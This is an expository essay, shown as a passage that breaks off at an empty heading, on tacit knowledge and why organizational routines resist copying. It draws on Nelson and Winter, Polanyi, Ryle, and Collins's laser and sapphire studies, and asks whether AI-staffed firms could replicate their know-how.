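# Tacit knowledge and sticky transfer as barriers to copying organizations

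## How organizations pass on what they know how to do

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person or group uses but has not stated, or cannot state. A machinist may hear that a lathe is about to jam but be unable to describe the sound. Similarly, a hospital ward may run smoothly at night though no document explains how. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who named the idea, summarized it by saying that we know more than we can tell. Companies, schools and public agencies rely on tacit knowledge for much of what they do well, which makes it hard for them to repeat their successes elsewhere. Even within one firm, a good practice often fails to spread between units, a difficulty that management scholars call internal stickiness.

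A routine is a pattern of coordinated work that an organization can repeat, such as the steps a restaurant kitchen follows to turn an order into a meal. Replication means reproducing a working routine at another site, and the fidelity of the copy is how closely it matches the original in ways that affect performance. Organizational inheritance is a broader term that covers any case where routines pass from one organization or unit to a later or separate one.

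Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect organizations staffed by AI systems to pass on their know-how easily, because a company can copy software but not people. Whether they are right depends on where an organization's know-how is held.

### Routines as organizational memory

Much later work starts from *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), by the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter. They modeled the firm on individual skill because they thought the textbook account, in which a firm picks the best technique from a known set, described working businesses poorly. A good tennis player serves without attending to each movement and could not fully explain how. Nelson and Winter proposed that routines are the skills of an organization. They run without the attention of top management, and much of the knowledge behind them is tacit.

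In their account, every member of an organization has a repertoire of things he or she can do, and treats incoming messages as calls for particular items in it. A message may be an order from a supervisor, a clock striking nine, a reading on a gauge, or a half-built car arriving on an assembly line, which makes the next operation possible and shows that it is due. Doing the job then creates a message for somebody else. The work as a whole succeeds only if people interpret these signals correctly, and the interpretations are local. A hand signal for "down a little more," for example, is useless unless the crane operator knows what it means.

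Nelson and Winter's best-known claim, that organizations "remember by doing", follows from this picture. Daily practice maintains people's skills and the coordination between their jobs. Nelson and Winter accepted that firms keep and need written records, but records hold only part of the knowledge. Even where a firm could write more down, it usually finds it cheaper to preserve the knowledge by using it. So long as all members know their own jobs, nobody has to understand the whole, so a plant can run a process too complex for any chief engineer to direct. The drawback is that routines fade with disuse. Staff who carry out a procedure only once every year or two lose skill, and drills are costly and work less well than actually carrying out the procedure.

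Most of this memory is in people's heads, but they can use it only in familiar surroundings, which include files and manuals, equipment in a certain state of repair and, above all, colleagues who know their own parts. A fire therefore destroys information as well as buildings. The surroundings also include a settlement about effort and authority, which Nelson and Winter call a truce. For example, an office may officially work from nine to five while little gets done before 9:30 or after 4:45. Everyone allows for this, and if some of the staff suddenly went back to the official rules, they could disrupt the work. The terms of such a truce are often unwritten, and nobody could write them out in full.

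Routines are therefore hard to pass on even within one building. When the only employee who knows which of several competing demands comes first leaves, the successor has to piece the job together from whatever clues remain, while colleagues in neighboring roles try to reshape it to their own advantage. Nelson and Winter, borrowing a term from biology, call the resulting change in the routine a mutation.

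Know-how is even harder to pass on to a second site. In Hungary, Polanyi watched a new imported machine for blowing electric lamp bulbs fail for a whole year to produce a single flawless bulb, while an identical machine worked well in Germany. Nelson and Winter used his observation to challenge standard production theory's assumption that a firm could double its output by building an identical plant with an identical workforce.

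Nelson and Winter argued that a firm can still replicate a routine it already runs by using it as a template, a working example that copiers can consult. It can send a few experienced people to the new plant or have newcomers train beside the present staff. Either way, it copies the system one role at a time, even though no one understands the whole. A few veterans may be enough, because the old plant can usually spare them and the new one gains a great deal from them. However, some people who do a job well teach it badly, and others would rather not reveal how easy their work is. The new workforce also has to reach a truce of its own. A rival that cannot look inside the original plant has no template to consult, although it may not need one if the product merely combines standard parts in a new way. Nelson and Winter judged success in economic terms, so the new plant need not be the same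 as the old one if it works about as efficiently.

Nelson and Winter based this account largely on everyday observation. They meant it for organizations that provide visibly the same goods or services over long periods, and thought it fit research laboratories and consulting firms badly. *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory* (1994) later supported the account with a laboratory study that located routines in procedural memory, which also holds physical skills such as riding a bicycle. It also warned that people can automatically carry a routine over into situations where it does harm.

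Winter (2016) acknowledged in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* that the idea has been better received in management than in economics. In *Are Routines Necessary for an Evolutionary Theory of the Firm?*, Foss (2006) traced the economists' coolness to the chapters that introduce routines, and doubted that an evolutionary theory needs them. The narrower question of copying can be studied without settling that dispute, because the lamp-bulb machine needs explaining whether or not routines act like genes.

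### Why fidelity matters to selection

In Nelson and Winter's theory profitable firms expand, taking their routines with them, while unprofitable firms search for new routines or shrink. How far an industry improves in this way depends on how much of a good routine's advantage survives the copying. Animal and plant breeders face the same problem, and their standard formula gives a feel for the quantities. The breeder's equation is

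R = h²S

Here S is the selection differential, the gap between the chosen parents' average and the whole population's average. R is the response, the gap between the offspring's average and that population average. Heritability, h², runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of the variation in a trait that parents reliably pass on.

Suppose a chain of repair shops has an average performance score of 100, and head office models its new shops on a group that averages 120, so S is 20. If h² is 0.25, the new shops will average 105, a gain of 5 points. If h² is 0.9, they will average 118, a gain of 18. Head office chose equally good models in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how much of their advantage passes to the new shops.

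The analogy assumes that one number can capture performance, that the relation between original and copy is linear, and that the new shops face much the same conditions as the old ones. It also assumes that whatever fails to pass on leaves the copy at the population average rather than below it, which the Hungarian bulb machine plainly contradicts. The figures 0.25 and 0.9 are there to illustrate the arithmetic and were not derived from data on companies.

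Heritability also differs from fidelity. If the best shops owed their scores to luck or to a new housing estate nearby, head office could copy their methods perfectly and gain nothing. High fidelity helps only when staff copy the features that caused the high scores.

Small losses also compound. Suppose each round of copying keeps the same fraction of the remaining lead, and nobody selects again between rounds. These assumptions are stricter than the breeder's equation requires. After four rounds, a 20-point lead shrinks to less than a tenth of a point if the fraction is 0.25, and to about 13 points if it is 0.9.

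### The claim that companies cannot replicate themselves

That compounding loss is the center of an argument by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*. He was answering the view that selection must operate wherever competitors with limited resources pass on their characteristics. His reply was to ask how much selection, and he took the measure from Price's equation, which in its simplest form reads

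change in average characteristic = covariance(relative fitness, characteristic)

An individual's relative fitness is the number of offspring it leaves compared with the average. An inherited characteristic becomes more common to the extent that its bearers' relative fitness is above average. Yudkowsky granted that companies compete, vary and die, and that one occasionally spins off another. But much of a company's character comes from its key officers, such as the chief executive, and no one can duplicate them for the new company. If the fourth generation of spin-offs hardly resembles the original company, the effects of selection can accumulate for only about four generations before they fade.

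DNA copies itself with roughly one error per hundred million bases per generation. A gene that confers a 3% advantage can therefore spread through a population over 768 generations and still be intact when a second gene that depends on it appears. Bankruptcy weeds out incompetent firms, but Yudkowsky compared this to the disappearance of short-lived stars from the night sky, because the surviving stars do not pass their durability on to new ones. In his view, people designed most of the intricate features of companies.

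In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that evolution needs variation, selection and replication, and that companies have only the first two. If companies could replicate, descendants of the best-run firm of fifty years ago would by now fill every industry. Instead, large gaps in efficiency between firms persist for years, and a division spun off from a great company may have nothing of what made the parent great. Branwen contrasted companies with the game-playing program AlphaZero, which anyone with the software can copy indefinitely with no loss of strength.

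Readers of Yudkowsky's post raised two objections that bear on both arguments. The first was that companies copy one another's successful ideas without reproducing. Another reader doubted that this happens much, since few American manufacturers had adopted statistical quality control decades after its introduction. The second objection was that selection can have large effects without building anything intricate, because a type that starts out rare may take over in a single step. This objection seems stronger for practical purposes. A chain that wants twenty more shops like its best one needs only one faithful round of copying, not the millions of generations it takes to evolve a complex organ.

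Branwen also flatly denies that companies replicate, which goes further than Nelson and Winter's account supports. They described replication as costly and imperfect, but easier for a firm extending its own routine than for an outsider copying it. In the breeder's equation, Branwen puts h² for companies near zero, while Nelson and Winter would expect it to vary from case to case. Neither Branwen nor Yudkowsky offered a measurement that would settle the disagreement.

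### Copying AI workers

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*, quoted Branwen's questions and argued that AI would remove the obstacle. He wrote that human firms cannot clone their culture or institutional knowledge because they consist of people, but that a firm staffed and managed entirely by AI systems could. He imagined Google with a million AI engineers, each as good as its most celebrated programmers, "with all their skills, judgment, and tacit knowledge intact". He argued that a company could also copy a whole team known to work well together, and that the copies could pool what each had learned.

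Patel called the essay loose speculation. He was 25% sure that it roughly describes how such firms would work, assuming that the descendants of today's language models can do basically anything a human can do. He also noted that General Motors might hire or clone the equivalent of any Tesla engineer and still lack Tesla's self-driving model and the driving data behind it.

The proposal addresses part of Nelson and Winter's account. If know-how lies partly in how colleagues work together, copying a whole team should preserve more of it than copying only its best member. But files, machines, customers and the understandings reached with human staff lie outside the team, and Patel's essay gives them little attention. Yudkowsky raised another problem, arguing that selection has no effect when every copy is identical, whether the copies are companies or self-copying machines. Patel expected millions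 of AI workers to supply new variation through experiments and lucky mistakes.

Testing the claim against current AI systems requires separating the things a company might copy. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over several steps using software tools. Its weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model responds to input. The prompt is the text given to the model, including standing instructions. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, manages its context (the material the model is processing at a given moment) and runs its actions. Agent memory is the set of records the agent keeps outside its weights and reads in later sessions.

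A kitchenware wholesaler might use an agent to check suppliers' invoices. A bill arrives for 420 plates against an order for 400. The harness passes the bill to the model with a prompt that includes a rule that the accounts manager must approve any mismatch. The model's weights determine its response, which is a request to look up the order. The harness runs the search and returns the result. The agent then writes to the manager, who explains that this supplier always ships 5% extra to cover breakages and that the firm agreed long ago to pay for the extras. The agent saves a note of the exception and her standing approval in its memory. When the next such bill comes, it reads the note and clears the payment without asking her, though its weights have not changed.

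The wholesaler now opens a second warehouse in another city and wants to use the agent there too. It can copy the weights, the prompt, the harness and the note about the plates in an afternoon. But the manager stays at the first warehouse, and the new one may buy its plates from a supplier nobody has made any arrangement with. Nelson and Winter's plants lost know-how because people could not state it, they did not want to share it, and it depended on colleagues, equipment and local understandings. Which of these barriers does copying an agent's weights, prompt, harness and memory remove?

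## Polanyi on knowing more than one can tell

Nelson and Winter drew on Polanyi for the idea that people cannot state some of their know-how. Polanyi was a chemist at Manchester who exchanged his chair for one in social studies in 1948. He developed his account at length in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and more briefly in two articles, *Tacit Knowing* (1962) and *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966). His short book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) opens with the remark that we can know more than we can tell. He meant this as a claim about all perception, skill and understanding, though management writers now use it as a slogan about experienced staff.

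### Attending from the clues to the whole

Polanyi described a person learning to feel their way in the dark with a stick. At first, they notice the stick jerking against their palm and fingers. With practice, they stop noticing the jerks and feel the tip of the stick touching a wall or a step. They still rely on the pressure against their hand, without which they would learn nothing about the wall, but their attention is now on what the stick touches.

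Polanyi called the awareness of the wall focal and the awareness of the pressure on the hand subsidiary. *Tacit Knowing* defines focal knowing as knowing a thing by attending to it, and subsidiary knowing as knowing a thing by relying on it to attend to something else. The pressure is the proximal (nearer) term and the wall is the distal (farther) term, and attention always runs from the first to the second. Integration is the act that joins them, so that the person perceives a series of jerks as a wall at a certain distance, and Polanyi called the wall the meaning of the jerks.

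Recognizing a face has the same structure, except that the clues are parts of the thing recognized. People can pick out an acquaintance at a glance, yet almost any description they give would fit millions of others. Polanyi mentioned that the British police assembled likenesses of suspects from a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features, but that the finished picture served as only one clue among others. He also told how Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognized him only after seeing a film of him walking. A list of features leaves out how they combine, and a witness who attended to the whole face may never have noted each feature separately.

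Some clues escape notice altogether. If people look through a pinhole in a sheet of paper at one of their own fingers while moving the finger back and forth, it seems to swell as it comes closer. Polanyi explained that the paper hides things at the edge of the visual field that normally help the finger appear a constant size. People can look at those things directly, but they cannot directly observe the contractions of their eye muscles, which also help. Subsidiary awareness is therefore not the same as the unconscious. A downhill skier may be intensely aware of controlling every part of his body and still be unable to explain how he balances.

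### The bicycle

Polanyi's standard example was the cyclist, who may have no idea of how he stays upright, or an entirely wrong one, and rides perfectly well. The physics of a steady turn is simple enough to write down. Suppose a cyclist rounds a curve of radius r at speed v, leaning inward at an angle θ from the vertical. His weight tends to pull the leaning bicycle down toward the inside of the curve. Rounding the curve has the opposite tendency, the one that presses a car's passengers toward the outside of a bend. The two balance when

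tan θ = v²/(gr)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 m/s². The rider's mass drops out because both effects are proportional to it. At 5 m/s on a curve with a radius of 10 m, v²/(gr) is 25/98, or about 0.255, so the lean is about 14 degrees.

In Polanyi's version of the rule, a rider who is off balance by an angle α must steer toward the side on which he is falling, along a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α. For small angles this agrees with the formula that uses tan α, because the tangent of a small angle nearly equals the angle in radians. Since the radius depends on the square of the speed, a cyclist who slows to 2.5 m/s while leaning by the same 14 degrees has to tighten his curve from a radius of 10 m to 2.5 m.

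A beginner who memorizes all this will still fall off. He has no instruments to measure his speed, lean and radius, and he would fall before he finished the calculation. Even if someone called out the right answer, he would not know what 14 degrees feels like. The formula also describes a turn that is already steady, so it leaves out how far and how soon to move the handlebars and when to straighten up.

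A good rider doesn't need the formula either. Through practice, the rider has learned to respond to the feeling of starting to fall by moving the arms and body, which keeps speed, lean and radius in roughly the right relation. An ordinary bicycle also does some of the correcting itself, because its front fork helps the wheel turn toward the side on which the bicycle is falling.

In *Personal Knowledge* Polanyi wrote that a skilled performer observes "a set of rules which are not known as such" to him. This claim is stronger than his example of the cyclist requires. A thrown ball also moves in agreement with an equation without following it. Unlike the ball, the cyclist learned and can correct himself, but his success shows only that he has a skill whose results fit the formula, not that the formula is somewhere in his head. That weaker claim is enough for anyone who wants to teach cycling,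 since the learner lacks the skill.

### How far Polanyi's claims hold

Polanyi's slogan covers at least three claims, some much better supported than others. The most modest is that people often have skills they have never put into words and could not if asked. Everyday life has many examples. Polanyi also cited experiments in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock when those syllables appeared, but could not correctly say which syllables they were. Another psychologist, Eriksen, disputed the finding in 1956 but, according to Polanyi, accepted it in 1960. Polanyi did not rely on these experiments for his case, and acknowledged that they covered a narrow range and did not show how such knowledge is structured.

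Polanyi's claim describes what a person can say at a given time, which may change. Motion studies can identify some of the movements that make up a skill, and Polanyi saw no conflict with his view, because the performer knew how to make those movements before anyone had described them. In one experiment he cited, people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel. The researchers detected the twitch by amplifying the muscle's electrical signal a million times, so they could describe a movement that the subjects could not. When an expert cannot explain a skill, others may still be able to, given enough equipment, time and money.

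Polanyi also claimed that attending to the parts of a performance disrupts it. A pianist who concentrates on his fingers can bring himself to a halt, and a batsman who watches his bat misses the ball. Similarly, the word "table" seems to lose its meaning when a person repeats it twenty times while attending to the movement of the lips. Polanyi presented the conflict as a matter of logic, because a person cannot attend exclusively to one thing while relying on it to attend to another. That is hard to deny, but it applies only to exclusive attention. The harm from partial attention has to be measured by experiment, and it presumably varies with the task and the performer.

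Polanyi's own qualifications weaken the claim further. He allowed that motion studies can help in training, that taking a pattern apart and putting it back together can deepen a person's grasp of it, and that attention to the parts hardly ever destroys their meaning completely. Pianists do practice fingering. The disruption also happens to the performer and does not stop a teacher from watching the fingers and describing what they do, so it is a weak reason for thinking that a skill cannot be written down.

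Polanyi's boldest claim is that no knowledge can be wholly explicit, because someone has to understand and apply whatever is written. He imagined a person who has never seen a car and learns a driving manual by heart. At the wheel, this person must still match the illustrations to real pedals and levers, and learn what the instructions mean by trying them. As the skill develops, the text moves to the back of the driver's mind. Adding definitions to the manual would not remove the difficulty, because definitions of things in the world eventually depend on pointing at examples, and the learner still has to work out which feature of the example the teacher means.

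This argument seems right as far as it goes. A rule for applying the manual would be one more text to apply, so at some point the reader must be able to act without another rule. But the argument applies to every text, so it cannot explain why some work and others fail. A cake recipe depends on unstated understanding just as the instructions for a bulb-blowing machine do, yet strangers bake from recipes every day, while the machine in Hungary failed for a year. Readers' existing knowledge and skills probably explain more of the difference.

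Shapin notes in *An Example of the Good Life* that people cannot write down how to ride a bicycle in a way that lets non-cyclists read the instructions and ride off. If "telling" a skill means enabling someone to perform it, then success depends on the listener as well as the words, since an experienced colleague may need only a page of notes that would mean nothing to a newcomer.

The management scholars Nonaka and Takeuchi popularized the idea that firms can convert tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge. Tsoukas, an organization theorist, argued that this misreads Polanyi, for whom some of what people know can never be put into words. Polanyi's text partly supports each side. He held that all knowledge ultimately rests on a tacit process, which rules out complete conversion. Yet he also wrote that turning attention to the particulars makes knowing less tacit, and that explicit inference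 then replaces tacit knowing "to this extent". On his account, a firm can interview its best technicians and write down what it learns, but it would be wrong to expect a reader of the document to be able to do their job. The sociologist Harry Collins later criticized Polanyi for failing to distinguish several reasons why knowledge goes untold.

### Apprenticeship and tradition

In *Personal Knowledge*, Polanyi argued that skills that teachers cannot fully put into words are passed on by example. The apprentice watches the master, imitates him in his presence, and picks up the rules of the craft, "including those which are not explicitly known to the master himself." This takes trust, because the apprentice has to follow the master's way of working before he can tell why it succeeds. Polanyi called this submitting to authority. He thought whole societies, too, can preserve this kind of knowledge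 only by submitting to a tradition.

Polanyi had science in mind as much as carpentry. Medical students spend weeks learning to see the true shapes in a lung X-ray. Their textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but Polanyi thought the lists useless until a student has learned to apply them at the bedside. An insect specialist needs years of practice to classify new specimens reliably among 800,000 known species.

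Polanyi argued that successful teaching does not show that the teacher has put the skill into words, because instructions work only through the pupil's own intelligent effort to carry them out. A pupil who succeeds has discovered something the teacher could not say and, having learned it, cannot say it either. On this view, each apprentice builds the skill again from examples and corrections, so the result depends on the apprentice's effort and on how much of the master's work he sees. Apprentices have nobody to watch if the previous generation has stopped practicing.

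An apprentice who absorbs a master's hidden rules uncritically will also absorb his bad habits, possibly without either of them noticing.

In *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology*, Gulick summarizes Polanyi as holding that apprenticeship teaches a skill far more effectively than words combined with trial and error. That is plausible for reading X-rays, because a student who misreads a film may not discover the mistake without an experienced radiologist. Cycling fits the general claim less well. A child can learn to ride with little more than encouragement, since the effects of each mistake are felt within a second or so. The need for a master seems to depend on how quickly and clearly learners can recognize their mistakes while doing the task, as well as on how much of the skill remains unstated.

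### Ryle's regress and the intellectualist reply

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle reached a similar position by a different route in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). His target was intellectualism, the view that knowing how to do something consists in knowing facts about it. He argued that the view leads to an infinite regress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out one version of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

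1. Anyone who performs an action uses their knowledge of how to do it.
2. Knowing how to do something is knowing some fact (the intellectualist view).
3. To use knowledge of a fact, a person must contemplate that fact.
4. Contemplating a fact is itself an action.

The first step implies that contemplating the fact uses knowledge of how to contemplate it. The second implies that this is knowledge of a further fact, which the person must also contemplate, and so on without end. Nobody could ever act. Since people do act, Ryle rejected the second step and concluded that know-how is not a kind of factual knowledge.

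In *Knowing How*, Stanley and Williamson (2001) defended intellectualism by arguing that no single reading of "action" makes the whole regress argument work. The first step is plausible only for intentional actions. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses his knowledge of how to tumble, but a clumsy person who trips does not. Contemplating a fact, however, need not be intentional. A driver who brakes at a red light uses her knowledge that the light is red without setting out to think about it. If her contemplation is not an intentional action, the first step does not apply to it and the regress never starts. Their reply built on the philosopher Carl Ginet, who in 1975 had also attacked the third step. He observed that a person leaving a room turns the knob and pushes without formulating the thought that this opens the door.

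Ryle's defenders have tried to revive the regress argument. Noë (2005), in *Against Intellectualism*, declined to defend Ryle's own version but thought that a similar one could succeed. Brian Weatherson proposed one in 2017 that concerns intelligent performances rather than intentional ones. Remembering to check a car's blind spot can be intelligent even if the driver never decides to do it, and so can bringing the right maxim to mind when several others were available. If every intelligent performance draws on know-how, then so does choosing the right fact. For the intellectualist, that know-how is knowledge of another fact, and using that fact intelligently raises the same problem.

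According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, intellectualists can answer that an intelligent act may be evidence of know-how without know-how guiding it, much as a tree's rings are evidence of its age. This answer blocks the regress but doesn't explain what guides a person to the right maxim, and that guidance is often what separates an expert from a trainee who has read the same handbook.

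Intellectualism also faces a more direct objection. Suppose a swimming instructor points to someone in the pool and truthfully tells a student, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The student believes her and now knows a fact about how to swim, but would still sink. Stanley and Williamson responded that the student knows the fact in the wrong way. On their account, someone who knows how to swim knows that a certain way of swimming is a way to swim, and thinks of it under a "practical mode of presentation." Critics have found this phrase obscure, and one of them, John Koethe, worried that it presupposes the know-how it is supposed to explain.

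Carlotta Pavese has tried to make the idea more precise by comparing it to a computer program. A program breaks a task into operations that a particular system can already carry out, and specifies how to combine them. Likewise, a person represents swimming practically if they represent it through instructions they can execute. This removes much of the obscurity, but the account still presupposes the ability to carry out the basic operations, and a follower of Ryle could fairly say that this reliance on ability was Ryle's point.

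### What the dispute changes for teaching

Ryle drew a practical lesson from the distinction: "Truths can be imparted, procedures can only be inculcated." Training someone in a procedure is more gradual than telling them a fact. An intellectualist who accepts practical modes of presentation gives nearly the same advice. The student at the poolside has already heard the relevant truth, so both would send her into the water. A firm can therefore decide whether to train its new staff or just give them a manual without settling the philosophical dispute.

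The dispute affects how one explains a failure. On Ryle's view, a written procedure that leaves people unable to do the work has conveyed facts when they needed an ability. On Pavese's version of intellectualism, one would check which of the individual steps the readers could already carry out. Given written instructions for closing a company's monthly accounts, an experienced bookkeeper may be able to follow them on the first day because each line calls for something she has done many times. A new graduate may fail at the third line, "reconcile the supplier balances," but breaking that line into smaller steps could help. Polanyi's driving manual is a more extreme case of the same problem, since its reader had never seen a car. Ryle could accept all of this, but he would add that the graduate must still be able to do the smallest steps.

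Neither side's arguments settle how long training takes, whether the expert is willing to teach, or whether anyone has yet found out what the expert is doing. The arguments also concern only what one person can tell or teach another, so they leave open whether a skill that nobody can describe could be copied some other way. People cannot copy such skills from each other directly, so they still have to use instruction, example and practice.

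## Collins on lasers, sapphire and three kinds of tacit knowledge

Harry Collins studied physics laboratories to see how much trouble unstated knowledge causes when one group of trained people tries to copy another, a question that arguments about bicycles and swimming don't settle. He wrote his 1971 master's dissertation on how physicists learned to build a new kind of laser, before he had heard of Polanyi. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, his 2011 reply to two reviewers, Collins recalled that he changed his subtitle after a journal referee told him he was writing about tacit knowledge.

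### Who could build a TEA laser

In the late 1960s, physicists were trying to make gas lasers more powerful by raising the gas pressure. Above a few thousandths of atmospheric pressure, the electric discharge that supplies the energy usually collapses into an arc instead of spreading evenly. A Canadian defense laboratory, which Collins called Origin, solved the problem by using pulses too short for an arc to form and sending them across the laser's axis. The result was the transversely excited atmospheric-pressure (TEA) laser. Origin first ran one in 1968 but kept it officially secret until announcing it in 1970. The equipment was cheap, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

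In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how the technique reached Britain. In the summer of 1971 he asked each laboratory he found for the names of others, and located seven in Britain that had built or were building a TEA laser. A questionnaire to every physics department in the country, a check of grant applications and a search of citations found no others. He interviewed staff at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories involved in passing the technique to Britain. Success was easy to recognize because the laser either worked or did not. Collins told Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that the beam of a working laser could make the laboratory wall smoke.

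Collins spoke to no one who had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and the sources included preprints and internal reports. The laboratories learned by visiting or telephoning one that had succeeded, or by exchanging staff with it. Four of the twelve main links through which the technique spread involved people moving for a long period, such as on a fellowship or student placement. Every laboratory that others learned from had a working laser of its own. Collins twice heard of failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one.

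Collins left open the possibility that someone could build a laser from print alone. Someone might even reinvent it without reading anything, and a British government laboratory and a French one had come within six months of Origin in building one of the more advanced designs. The early articles were also a poor test of what writing can convey, because their authors mainly wanted to establish that they had been first. A scientist at Origin admitted that published articles never contained enough for anyone else to repeat the work. A later article gave much more detail, including scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. One American university laboratory set out to build a laser from it, but first telephoned the authors to check the tolerances, and after the call decided to make the electrodes from a different material. Collins did not yet know whether the attempt would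 succeed.

Nearly fifty years later, Collins told Physics Today that the journals had contained very good information, but that nobody could make the laser work without having spent time in a laboratory that had one. This claim is stronger than his 1974 account, which is safer to rely on. The 1974 account describes the first journal article as insufficient and includes telephone calls among the ways people learned.

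### What the laser builders did not tell each other

The people who might have supplied the missing information did not know all of it themselves. One laboratory's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, which builders then thought insignificant, and a scientist at Origin noticed this only because of his previous experience. Inductance is a circuit's opposition to changes in current, so it matters in a device that depends on very short pulses. Collins later described a similar wiring problem. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold a heavy capacitor close to the top electrode. An accurate circuit diagram does not show how long the wires should be, so those who had only the diagram naturally put the capacitor on the bench, and the longer lead had too much inductance for the laser to work.

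With the electrodes, the recipients had the opposite problem. They had too much instruction and could not tell which parts they could ignore. One source laboratory supplied equations for the electrodes' curved shape and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A laboratory that took this seriously found the job impossible. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminum banister rail. Both worked well. Collins estimated that cooperation between the British laboratories could have saved about six months and £2,000.

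Even the developers understood their laser poorly. One told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how it worked. Unsurprisingly, another British group that built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser couldn't get it to work and gave up without finding out why.

Scientists also held things back. Nobody reported being refused a visit, but hosts might show only part of the apparatus, or answer questions without volunteering anything. One said he always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth." This works well against beginners, because a visitor who does not know that the transformer matters will not ask about it. The universities feared that better-equipped rivals would take their ideas. The government laboratory that led the field in Britain had little to fear from rivals, so most of the other laboratories learned from it. Eleven of the twelve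 links grew out of some earlier exchange or acquaintance. One existed because a physicist had been best man at the wedding of someone who worked at the source laboratory.

Collins acknowledged that the field he chose suited his argument unusually well, because it was new and much of the skill was visible in the apparatus. His evidence that contact mattered is strong for this group of laboratories. It is much weaker evidence that nobody could have written down what the contact supplied, since a detail such as the length of a wire is easy to state once somebody knows that it matters.

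### Measuring the Q of sapphire

Collins found a more stubborn case among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves with lasers and mirrors. They wanted mirrors made of a material that rings with a very pure tone, because such mirrors add less noise to the signal. The usual measure of this property is the quality factor, Q. For an object ringing at frequency f,

Q = πfτ

where τ is the time that the vibration takes to shrink to about 37% of its original size. A small sapphire crystal might ring at 40,000 cycles per second. If its Q is 400 million, τ is about 53 minutes, and the vibration shrinks by nearly a third in the 20 minutes or so that a good measurement takes. (Collins mentioned ringing times of tens of years, apparently because he read Q itself as a number of seconds.)

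Collins (2001) reported in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* that Vladimir Braginsky's team at Moscow State University had claimed sapphire Qs of up to 400 million for about twenty years. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match them, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had got above about 50 million. Some Western physicists doubted the claim, and others could not rule out that the Russians had better crystals.

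In 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and then a Russian physicist, whom Collins called Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and over three weeks the group hung it in 20 different ways without getting a Q above 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and replied that this piece was not as good as he had said. They believed him because they had watched him work and had seen his adjustments improve their results. He came back in 1999 with another piece, and after a week of very long days the group measured a Q of over 100 million. American-grown sapphire gave a similar result, so the high Q did not depend on Russian crystals. One of the Glasgow physicists later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

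The experimenter hangs a sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing and records how fast the vibration dies away. Energy that leaks into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air makes the cylinder's Q look lower than it is. The Glasgow group had used steel piano wire, while Checkhov used fine silk. He also kept the thread as short as possible, which made it less likely to vibrate at the same frequency as the crystal and drain its energy. On trial runs he accepted a poorer vacuum, which halved the two and a half hours Glasgow had spent pumping out the air. He greased the thread with lard, or by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow physicists adopted the ear method but found that some of them didn't have the right type of skin for it to work.

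Some of this was already in print. A book by Braginsky and two colleagues recommended a film of fat, such as pork fat, where the thread touches the crystal. One of its diagrams showed a very short thread, although a reader could easily have taken the diagram for a simplified sketch. But the Glasgow group lacked a sense of which details deserved days of work. Their leader said that Checkhov had taught them patience above all. They used to accept a reading once several runs agreed, whereas Checkhov would keep making tiny changes for days.

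Collins sorted the knowledge that scientists pass on through personal contact into five kinds.

| Kind | Why it stays unshared | Example from the sapphire work |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The expert keeps a trick back, or a journal has no room for it | Trial runs need only a moderate vacuum |
| Mismatched salience | The expert does not realize what the learner needs to hear, and the learner does not know what to ask | The thread should be very short |
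| Ostensive | Pointing, showing or touching conveys what words and pictures cannot | How much grease is enough |
| Unrecognized | The expert does something important without realizing that it matters | Some of the handling of threads and clamps |
| Uncognized or uncognizable | People do it without knowing how, as they speak their native language | None, because both groups shared the same broad scientific language |

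Collins thought the vacuum and the length of the thread could each belong to either of the first two kinds, and that greasing involved three kinds at once. He also defined tacit knowledge broadly enough to include things people merely had not written down, so his cases alone cannot show that any knowledge is impossible to put into words.

It was also possible to reach a high Q without personal contact. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly mentioned that it had repeated the Russian result independently, using tungsten wire. But the sapphire case does show that copiers need to know how hard a task is, which the laser study had only hinted at. Someone who expects to learn to ride a bicycle in one minute will soon decide that bicycles cannot be ridden. The Glasgow group kept going after months of failure because they had come to trust the man who told them it could be done. Collins suggested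 that scientists could record some of this knowledge by reporting how many attempts a result took at first and how many it still took.

He also described how difficult procedures become routine. Researchers may work out why a step matters and write it down, or the skill may spread from person to person until it is common. Sometimes a manufacturer builds the procedure into a machine, so later users never need the skill.

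Skills that depend on practice can also disappear when people stop practicing them. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi examined this possibility for nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). If designers stopped designing weapons and trained no successors, the physics would still be recorded in libraries, but a later generation might have to rediscover part of the craft.

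### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

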